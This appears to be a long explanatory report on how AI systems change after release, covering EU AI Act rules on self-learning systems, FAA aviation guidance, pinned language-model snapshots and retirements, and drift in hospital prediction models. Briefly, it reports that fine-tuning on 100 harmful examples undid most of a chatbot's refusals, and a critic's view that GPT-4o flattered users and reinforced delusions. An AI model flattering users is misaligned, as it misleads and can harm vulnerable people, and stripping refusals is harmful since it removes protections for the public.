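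The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, limits the exception to changes that the provider determined and assessed in advance. So a provider who only announces that the system will learn from its users probably does not qualify.

Suppose the vendor of the applicant-ranking system writes that the software will retrain itself every week on applications for the same jobs, that its accuracy will stay within 2 points of the assessed version's, and that shortlisting rates for different ethnic groups will stay within 5 points of each other. If the vendor also tests whether the software can keep to those limits, a weekly update that stays within them needs no new assessment. If an update lowers accuracy by 6 points, the exception does not cover it. CERRE reads the exception similarly, as covering learning that stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

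The exception may not cover a system that engineers retrain by hand, because the preamble describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But the provider of such a system can also rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which leaves out any change that the provider foresaw or planned. That wording could be easier to satisfy, since a provider can foresee a change without describing its limits.

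### How detailed must the description be?

The Act doesn't make clear how precise the advance description must be. The vendor in the example gave numerical limits, but nothing in Article 43(4) clearly requires them, so another vendor might promise only that accuracy will not fall "materially". It's also unclear whether a provider must specify the data it will learn from or the test that each update must pass. The FDA's guidance covers both at length.

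Providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly, because a broader description exempts more of their later updates. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for this reason. The incentive matters more when a company assesses itself. Most systems on the list of sensitive uses, including those for hiring, don't need an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out the types of system that outside assessors can qualify to examine, and the only types from that list are biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition. A vendor of hiring systems would therefore both write and approve its own description of future changes. With an FDA plan, agency staff at least read the description before the device goes on sale.

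The Act gives no general figure for how much a system has to change before the change affects compliance. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, for example, the system may still be accurate enough for its purpose. CERRE recommends that the Commission publish criteria, with numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and don't count. EU guidance on medical devices already gives such examples for software.

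Small updates can also add up, as with bio-creep in medical devices. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification. That could benefit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to CERRE's series of papers, though CERRE states that its authors work independently.

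The periodic check would still miss problems that arise between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to warn nurses when a patient deteriorates afterwards. The warning system sets its alarm threshold according to the first system's estimate. Suppose the maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and many elderly patients move from high to medium risk. The warning system now waits for worse symptoms before it sounds the alarm for these patients, even though its own maker has changed nothing. The recalibration may still have improved the risk estimates.

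There is still no official guidance on most of these points. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. According to CERRE, the Commission is preparing separate guidance on substantial modification. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

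### The duty to control feedback loops

Article 15(4) also requires providers to develop high-risk systems that continue to learn after release in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

A hiring system shows how such a loop can start. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 50 from each of two equally able groups, and the software slightly underrates the second group. The employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores, 16 from the first group and 4 from the second, and hires a quarter of the people it interviews from each group. That makes 4 hires from the first group and 1 from the second. If the software learns from these results and counts everyone else as unsuitable, the success rates look like this:

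$$\frac{4}{50} = 8\% \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{1}{50} = 2\%.$$

The next version learns to rate people in the first group as four times as likely to be suitable, although the employer hired the same share of interviewees from each group. That version will probably put forward even fewer people from the second group. The provider could reduce this effect by training only on applicants whom the employer interviewed, or by asking the employer to interview a few applicants at random.

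The exception in Article 43(4) doesn't remove this duty. A provider could retrain every week exactly as described and still break the law by letting the bias grow. To detect the bias, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The Omnibus lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, if they meet a list of safeguards. But Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit on the remaining bias, so providers have to judge what "as far as possible" requires.

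### Modified general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The idea of a substantial modification fits these models badly, because they have no single intended purpose and no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against.

According to CERRE's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a company modifying somebody else's model may become the provider of the result if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification should use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

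Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to undo most of a chatbot's refusals. Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether a company has in effect built a new model, but a poor guide to whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything, because it has changed the system's purpose.

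Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a medical product built on a general-purpose model can also behave differently after the model's maker retrains the model, even if the hospital has done nothing. The product's provider remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but may lack a contract that compels the model's maker to supply information. Khan and Saeed recommend asking for that information as a condition of purchase.

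### Later dates favour old systems

No one has to comply with the high-risk requirements yet. The Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the exception for planned learning unchanged. Because of the delay, providers will probably not seriously test the limits of that exception for another year or more.

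The Omnibus also clarifies that a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date generally has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company with an old hiring system can therefore delay compliance by leaving the design alone, even if the system is becoming less accurate. The text doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change if the software learns new weights but keeps the same structure, so a company that wants to avoid the rules might choose not to retrain.

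### Aviation separates finished learning from continued learning

Civil aviation falls largely outside the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act relies on existing aviation laws to incorporate its requirements. The Omnibus tells the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include the duty on feedback loops, but the exception for planned learning is in another part of the Act. Future aviation rules could therefore control feedback loops without allowing any learning in flight.

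The EU's aviation agency, EASA, introduced an AI roadmap four years before the FAA published its own in August 2024, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a strategy rather than a regulation, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA avoids the more common terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think "online" means connected to the internet.

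A maker of learned AI can collect data from flights and train a new version, but must show that each version is safe before sending it to aircraft. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for such systems, though not its detailed software guidance. Engineers normally trace each piece of software to a requirement. They can't do this for the individual weights of a neural network, so the FAA wants new methods, including much more stress testing. It is working these out project by project and wants companies to gain experience first with lower-risk uses, such as small drones.

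The FAA concludes that "it is not possible to qualify each version" of a learning AI system, because the software may change from one moment to the next. A maker would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, or build checks into the conditions in which the system operates. The agency describes this as a subject of continuing research and says such systems may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or repeated certification.

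Self-adjusting controllers are much older than these documents, and one contributed to a fatal accident. In November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's adaptive controller changed its own gain, which is how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. The gain should be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, and lower in denser air, where the same movement has a much larger effect. On this flight the controller failed to reduce it. The controller was one of several factors in the accident. It was also far simpler than a neural network that learned in flight, which could change thousands of weights at once.

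### One weekly update under both regimes

The table compares how two systems would be treated if a company wanted to update them every Sunday night using the previous week's data. One is an applicant-ranking system under the AI Act, once the high-risk requirements apply. The other is a camera system that helps an aircraft find the runway, under the FAA's approach.

| The weekly change | Applicant-ranking system in the EU | Runway camera in the United States |
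|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the software and stay within limits they described before release | Probably no new assessment | The maker has to show that the new version is safe before aircraft use it |
| The software retrains itself within those limits | No new assessment, but the provider must control feedback loops | No established route to approval |
| The update falls outside the limits | A new assessment if the change affects compliance | The maker has to show that the new version is safe, as for any other update |
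| The software takes on a new purpose | A new assessment | The maker has to show that the new function is safe |

Under the AI Act, the hiring vendor could release 52 versions a year without any outside body seeing one. The aircraft company probably couldn't release versions weekly. If it needed six weeks to show that a version was safe and worked on one version at a time, it could release about eight a year. The FAA accepts that the need for evidence limits how often makers can update, and wants methods that require less work for smaller revisions.

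The stricter rule for aircraft makes sense, since one bad update could kill hundreds of people. But hiring mistakes are much harder to notice, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas a pilot can often see that the camera has misplaced the runway.

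## Does a pinned model snapshot stay the same?

A company that builds a product on somebody else's language model usually can't freeze the model itself, because the weights stay on the provider's computers and the company's software only sends requests to them through an API (application programming interface). To keep its product stable, the company can pin a snapshot, which means asking for one fixed version by name. Providers generally keep the weights behind that name unchanged, but they can change the software around the weights, and they eventually withdraw the snapshot.

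### What a customer pins

Some model names refer to a single snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider redirects to newer versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one alias that the company regularly redirects. OpenAI usually puts the date in a snapshot's name, as in its *GPT-5.5*, and Anthropic did the same until its Claude 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each newer Claude name still refers to one fixed version, though it has no date. Google divides its names into stable, preview, latest and experimental, and promises only that stable models "usually don't change". Google's release notes record some exceptions.

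| Name in the request | Company | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | OpenAI | One fixed snapshot |
| gpt-5.5 | OpenAI | The default snapshot, which is the one above |
| chat-latest | OpenAI | The newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, whichever that is |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | Anthropic | The newest dated snapshot of Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Anthropic | One fixed snapshot, despite the missing date |
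| gemini-3.5-flash | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash until 8 October 2026, and Gemini 3.6 Flash since |
| gemini-flash-latest | Google | The newest Flash release, which may be a preview |

Customers can't tell from a model's name whether it will keep pointing to the same model. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that its undated names move to newer models, but the mistake is easy to make because a similar-looking Google name has moved to a newer model.

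Providers advise customers to pin a model version for important products. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect a model's behaviour to change between snapshots, and so to pin a version and run "evals", which are tests of their own application. An older page of Anthropic's documentation, *All models*, recommended aliases for experiments and dated versions for products in use.

Suppose a shop's software prompts a model to sort emails and reply with the single word "refund" or "complaint". A newer version of the model replies "This looks like a refund request." People who chat with the model may well prefer the fuller answer, but the shop's software breaks because it can read only the single word. If the shop has pinned the old version, it can find the problem in a test and fix it before switching.

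People who use a chatbot directly usually can't choose a pinned snapshot. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT without changing its name.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics problems, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require several facts at once, coding tasks, US medical licensing exams and visual puzzles. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

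The other results were mixed. GPT-3.5 became much better at the prime-number task over the same three months. GPT-4 improved on questions that require several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse at them. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, and both models made more formatting mistakes in their code.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but a lower score doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Suppose a model can't identify primes at all and simply guesses "prime" 84% of the time. On a list made up only of primes, it scores 84%. If an update makes it guess "prime" 51% of the time, its score on the same list falls to 51%. On a list that is half primes and half composites, it would have scored 50% both times:

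$$0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.5.$$

The formatting mistakes raise a similar doubt, because a program with sound logic can fail a test if the model wraps it in extra text. The researchers point to a decline in how well GPT-4 followed instructions as one common cause of the changes. The difference may not matter much to a customer, whose product stops working either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model has forgotten something and whether a better prompt would bring it back.

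*ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT through much of the same year, has the same difficulty. ChatGPT's score on a reading test called SQuAD fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, and the researchers suggested that an update had made it forget some abilities. But this score, called F1, also penalises extra words. If the right answer is "Paris", the reply "It was in Paris" scores 40% because one of its four words matches. A wordier model would therefore score lower even if it understood the text equally well.

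*ChatLog* is more useful for the timing of the changes it recorded. ChatGPT's scores shifted noticeably between March and April and again between June and July, and the researchers inferred that the model had stayed the same in April and May. This pattern is what we would expect if a company replaced one locked version with another. A model that learned from its users every day would probably have changed more gradually.

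### What can change while the weights stay the same

Pinning a model snapshot fixes its weights, but much of the system lies outside them. Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model name. It says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, which occasionally produces what it calls "minor" differences in behaviour. If a customer notices an unexpected difference under the same model name, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

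If a service uses a pinned model to answer pharmacists' questions about drug doses, its answers could still change in several ways without any further training.

- The provider makes its safety filter stricter. The filter is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers, and it might now block questions about lethal doses that the model would have answered.
- The router sends requests to a different group of servers, whose chips do the arithmetic slightly differently.
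- The provider adds a hidden instruction ahead of the customer's own prompt, such as "keep answers brief", and the model starts to omit a warning.
- New sampling logic changes how the software chooses each word from the model's list of probabilities.
- The provider updates the serving software, which now performs the same calculations in a different order.
- To save memory, the provider rounds the weights, so that 0.7312 becomes 0.73. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the model's size, but its answers may get slightly worse.

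Rounding the weights is a borderline case, because they are then only approximately the ones the customer tested. Anthropic's promise about weights and configuration seems to rule it out for an existing model name. Customers of other providers would have to check what the name covers.

The order of the calculations matters because computers round numbers as they go. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 plus 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions for each word. The order can vary with the batch size, which causes the small differences in arithmetic mentioned earlier.

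Most of these differences are too small to matter. They change the answer when two possible next words have almost equal scores, so that a tiny error reverses their order. The model then reads its own new word as part of the text, and the rest of the answer can go a different way. Suppose this happens to one word in 2,000. The chance that it happens at least once in an answer of $n$ words is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^n,$$

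or about 2.5% for an answer of 50 words and 22% for one of 500. The one-in-2,000 rate is invented, but it shows why long answers vary more than short ones.

Until recently a customer could also usually control how much deliberate randomness went into the choice of words. The model gives each possible word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

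where $T$ is the "temperature". If two words score 2.0 and 1.9, the first has a 52% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 73% chance at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the first word every time.

Customers are losing control over the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 removes it, and earlier versions already reject unusual values for the newest Claude models. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. To test such a model, a customer has to ask each question several times and compare the range of answers, since a single answer shows little.

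### Detecting a change from outside

In the summer of 2026, a developer posted *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* on Google's forum. The developer's software sent the model batches of 33 short audio clips to categorize and score from 0 to 100. The settings had been the same since April, with the temperature at 0, but the answers had recently become less consistent. The developer asked whether Google had replaced the model without changing its name. Google's release notes record no change to that model in July.

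One developer's impression is weak evidence, partly because even an unchanged model's answers vary at temperature 0. A proper audit would compare answers from two periods and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a company sends its pinned model the same borderline message 100 times in March and 100 times in July, and the model labels it unsafe 70 times in March and 50 times in July. If the model had not changed, a gap this large would appear about 3 times in 1,000. With 20 attempts in each month and the same percentages, it would appear almost one time in five, so the company could conclude very little.

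The company has to save the March answers at the time, because it can't query the old system later. Even if the new answers clearly differed, the company couldn't tell whether the provider had changed a filter, a prompt or the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main commercial models, so only the provider can investigate further.

### A snapshot lasts until the provider retires it

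Anthropic retires old models to free up capacity for new ones, and it gives customers at least 60 days' notice. On 30 September 2026 it announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. The snapshot dates from September 2025, so a customer who adopted it immediately could use it for about 14 months. Anthropic gave longer notice for some older models, including about six months for Claude 2, but every announcement since December 2025 has given roughly two months.

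OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, announcing on 11 June 2026 that the model would shut down on 11 December. But it gave three months' notice for the dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. These look like generally available models, and OpenAI's list includes no reason for the shorter notice.

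Two or three months' notice may be too short for a customer that has to prove its product still works. Replacing a model is a bigger change than the modest medical software updates discussed earlier. If the old and new models disagree on 12% of cases, detecting a 2-point fall in accuracy takes about 2,350 confirmed cases, even when both models answer the same ones. A company that began collecting cases on the day of Anthropic's announcement would need about 39 a day to finish in time. A company that already had a test set could run the comparison in an afternoon, so it makes sense to build one well before a retirement notice arrives.

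When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of it. Its self-serve fine-tuning platform will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027, so a company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it eight days after its last chance to train a replacement there.

### Errors and silent replacements

After retiring a model, a provider can refuse requests for the old name or send them to another model. Anthropic refuses them, so the customer's software gets an error. Google Cloud's *Model versions* also mentions errors when models reach their retirement dates, and gives customers a quick procedure for fixing them.

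Google has sometimes redirected requests for one Gemini model to another. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the same day it redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, although Google's example of a stable name was gemini-3.5-flash. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations*, the company announces deprecations in its release notes, but the notes contain no earlier warning about either model. Google may have warned customers by email.

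An error does more immediate damage, but the customer notices it. After a redirect, the product keeps running on a model the customer has never tested. A redirect is probably better for a game, but it could be much worse for the dose service, because the software that receives the answers can't distinguish a wrong one from a right one.

Providers can also close a snapshot to new customers while existing ones keep access. One developer reported, in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, that a new project got an error from a model before its published shutdown date. In September 2026 Google confirmed that it was limiting the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them, and that it would keep the models running until further notice. Existing customers thus got more time than the published date had suggested, but outside researchers who had never used the models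 could no longer check earlier results on them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and withdrew the alias chatgpt-4o-latest around 17 February, according to the blog of AI CERTs, a company that sells certifications. The dated snapshots remained available to developers, so a company could keep building on GPT-4o for about 11 months after ordinary users lost it.

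Many of those users were attached to the model and campaigned to keep it. One critic, cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model*, saw the campaign as a sign of a problem with the model. He argued that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, and that it pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. That may be true of some users, but people also object when a company withdraws a harmless product they are used to, so the campaign alone doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

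The critic's argument does reveal a drawback of pinning, since a fixed version keeps its faults as well as its strengths. If a model flatters people, every customer who has pinned it keeps getting flattered until the provider retires that version. The two GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's list date from August and November 2024, before the flattering update of 2025, so keeping them available didn't preserve that fault.

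Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, users have to give up something they value and researchers lose access for comparisons. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again someday. This would allow later study, but it doesn't help a customer whose product depends on the model now. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

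### Keeping a copy of the weights

A customer can avoid being forced to stop using a model by choosing one with open weights, which anyone can download. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, comes in a version with 31 billion weights, or about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. The customer can store that file indefinitely and compute a checksum, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The customer can recompute the checksum years later to confirm that the weights are the same ones it tested, whereas a customer of a closed model has to trust the provider on this.

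The customer also has to keep the serving software, prompts and settings, since changing any of these can alter the answers. It takes over the provider's other work as well, such as running the servers, filtering dangerous requests and fixing faults. Small companies often pay a host to do this, and the host can round the weights or change the software, as any provider can. But the customer can download the original weights, run them on a rented machine for a day and compare the answers with the host's.

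## What does a frozen system lose over time?

A frozen model can become less accurate because the world keeps changing while its weights stay the same. Researchers have studied this most closely in hospitals, where later records often show whether a prediction was right. Some hospital models got noticeably worse within months, while others worked well for years, so a model's age is a poor guide to whether it needs replacing.

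### Why a fixed model gets worse

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a comparison of EuroSCORE's estimates with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients had apparently become riskier on the factors the model counts, but *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes the growing error to rapid improvement in outcomes. By 2011, a hospital where 5% of patients died could have looked better than expected, although its death rate was nearly twice the average.

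An owner can also change the population a model serves by using it more widely. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 this fell to about one in 136, because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still one in 22.

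Hospitals also change their instruments and records. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that staff at the Mayo Clinic changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan. An algorithm that relied on those scans then stopped running because the routing software no longer recognised them. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined how models for diagnosing breast cancer performed after a manufacturer updated the software in ultrasound machines. Some still performed well and others did not.

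People adapt to models too. Scammers reword their messages until they get past a filter, and doctors' responses to an alarm change the recorded outcomes, as described earlier. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care records in which using models that predict kidney injury and death could impair their own performance and that of other models. If doctors respond to a kidney alarm by changing a patient's drugs, for example, the input to a model that predicts death from drug records will contain patterns that were absent from its training data.

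### How fast models have decayed

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on 32 sets of data about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They chose data with no abrupt changes. In thousands of simulated releases, they trained each model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. Their measure was the ratio

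$$E(\Delta t) = \frac{\text{error at age } \Delta t}{\text{error when new}},$$

so a model whose error had doubled would score 2. Performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data.

The type of model mattered as well as the data. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. The 91% figure counts slow declines along with sharp ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it does not estimate how many medical tools will get worse.

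In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four hospital AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. He measured their AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

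| What the system predicts | AUROC before release | AUROC after six months or more | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

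In the first two systems, calibration worsened within the first six months, while AUROC barely changed. The systems still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but a rule such as "call a doctor if the risk exceeds 20%" would have flagged too many or too few. The study covers one healthcare organisation and doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

Two simulations in Perth, Australia, showed the same pattern over longer periods. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Ethan Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed five years of records from a children's hospital that admits about 38 children a day. The model estimates each child's chance of admission, and the sum of these chances predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019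 to 0.799 in 2024, and its average error grew from 2.73 beds a day to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the error in 2024 was about 1.8 beds. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), by the same lead researchers, covers a second hospital. A frozen model's AUROC held up well there over six years, but its error averaged 7.4 beds a day, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 for retrained versions.

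A model's measured performance can fall without the model getting worse at its task. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses an algorithm called CAN to estimate which of more than five million veterans will die or go into hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. The share of them who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

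Most of that fall happened because fewer veterans died or went into hospital. The overall rate dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the algorithm caught about 48% of these cases in both years. If it had caught exactly the same share, the figure would still have fallen to about

$$\frac{0.484 \times 2.97\%}{10\%} \approx 14.4\%.$$

The extra false alarms made the high-risk group less reliable for a quality measure on palliative care, but they would have been hard to avoid with any algorithm that always flagged a tenth of veterans.

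### Models that held up

The same algorithm showed no significant drift between its 2016 and 2018 scores. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also followed LACE+, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, from January 2018 to March 2022. Its predictions showed no trend for the first two and a half years, but may have tended slightly to overestimate in the last year.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, found that model performance declined slowly over a decade. On patients from 2018, a model trained only on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for a model trained on patients from 2017. The model from 2013 scored higher than both, at 0.881. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so these figures don't show whether the older models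 still estimated the size of the risk accurately.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined calibration at two hospitals and found no clear rise in error over the years. But it measured error after the models' risk scores had been adjusted, so the result is weaker evidence about unadjusted models. A model's performance can also be stable but mediocre. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared methods for building long-lasting models of suicide risk. The steadiest method had an average AUROC of only 0.808, while a slightly less steady one reached 0.881.

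Models that predict much the same thing can decay at different speeds. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found that its models performed about as well in 2023 as in 2022. Resistance rates had been fairly stable. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* used a chemical profile of the bacteria instead, and its models' performance fell within 6 to 12 months, most of all for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The researchers suspected that the bacteria had changed.

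### When retraining helps little or does harm

Retraining made almost no difference in the bloodstream study, where the original models, fully retrained models and models updated with the latest year's data gave similar results in 2023. Retraining can also slow a decline without stopping it. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a frozen fraud detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. The best retrained version, trained on data from the period before, scored 0.22 in the last period.

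More frequent retraining isn't always better. At the Perth children's hospital, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly, and retraining every six months gave a slightly smaller bed error than retraining every three. At the second hospital, the results of retraining every three months and every six months did not differ significantly.

Part of the difficulty is choosing which data to use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a study in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. But the second Perth hospital's models were trained on all the data collected so far, and their bed error still rose over the years. The researchers thought the old records might be outweighing recent changes.

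Retraining a model can do harm when its own use has distorted the records. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports the intensive-care simulation team's warning that indiscriminate updates would cause false alarms and unnecessary testing.

Sometimes a much smaller repair is enough. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, based on a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes a change in the overall level of risk from a change in how much each factor matters. Many individual factors had shifted, but the shifts partly cancelled out, and the model as a whole mainly overestimated the level. A maker can correct that by adding one number to every prediction:

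$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the old risk, $p'$ is the corrected risk and $a$ is chosen to match recent outcomes. For EuroSCORE's 2011 figures, $a$ would be about −1.05, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. This would work only if the model still ranked patients correctly. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney-injury model whose developers monitored it for six years and needed only one full retraining and two such recalibrations to keep its calibration good.

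### Detecting decay without the right answers

The surest way to find out whether a model has decayed is to compare its predictions with what happened, but the outcomes are often known only later. In Kopanitsa's study, staff learned within one to three days whether a patient had needed intensive care, but confirming an outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. For some systems, such as hiring software, the outcomes may never be known. Makers therefore also watch signals that are available immediately.

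**Inputs.** Software can check whether the data still look like the training data. The Mayo Clinic counts the weekly runs of each of its 17 imaging algorithms and raises an alert when a new scanner model appears. It learned from the counts that two algorithms had stopped running. Kopanitsa found that missing or late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration.

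Input checks miss changes in what the inputs mean. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a method that retrains a model only when a statistical measure of drift rises, without needing to know the right answers. On artificial, financial and web-traffic data, the method came close to the accuracy of daily retraining with far fewer updates (15% as many on the artificial data). It did much worse on heart recordings, because the link between recordings and diagnoses had changed and the measure responded too weakly or too late. Input checks can also raise false alarms. In Vela's tests, one model's errors hardly changed for years while the number of patients in its data drifted downwards.

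**Outputs.** Software can also track predictions, such as the average risk or the share of people flagged. This catches a model that suddenly flags half of a hospital's patients, but it can miss a serious error in the predicted risk. The veterans' algorithm predicted an average risk of 3.7% for both 2016 and 2020, although the actual rate had fallen to 3.0%. The share of veterans flagged couldn't have revealed the problem either, because the algorithm ranks veterans, so the share in the top tenth is always the same.

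**Delayed outcomes.** Outcomes reveal both of these faults, but they show how the model performed weeks or months earlier, and treatment may have altered them. The choice of measure can also delay detection. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the decline in Kopanitsa's first two systems several months late.

### Missing facts and missing skills

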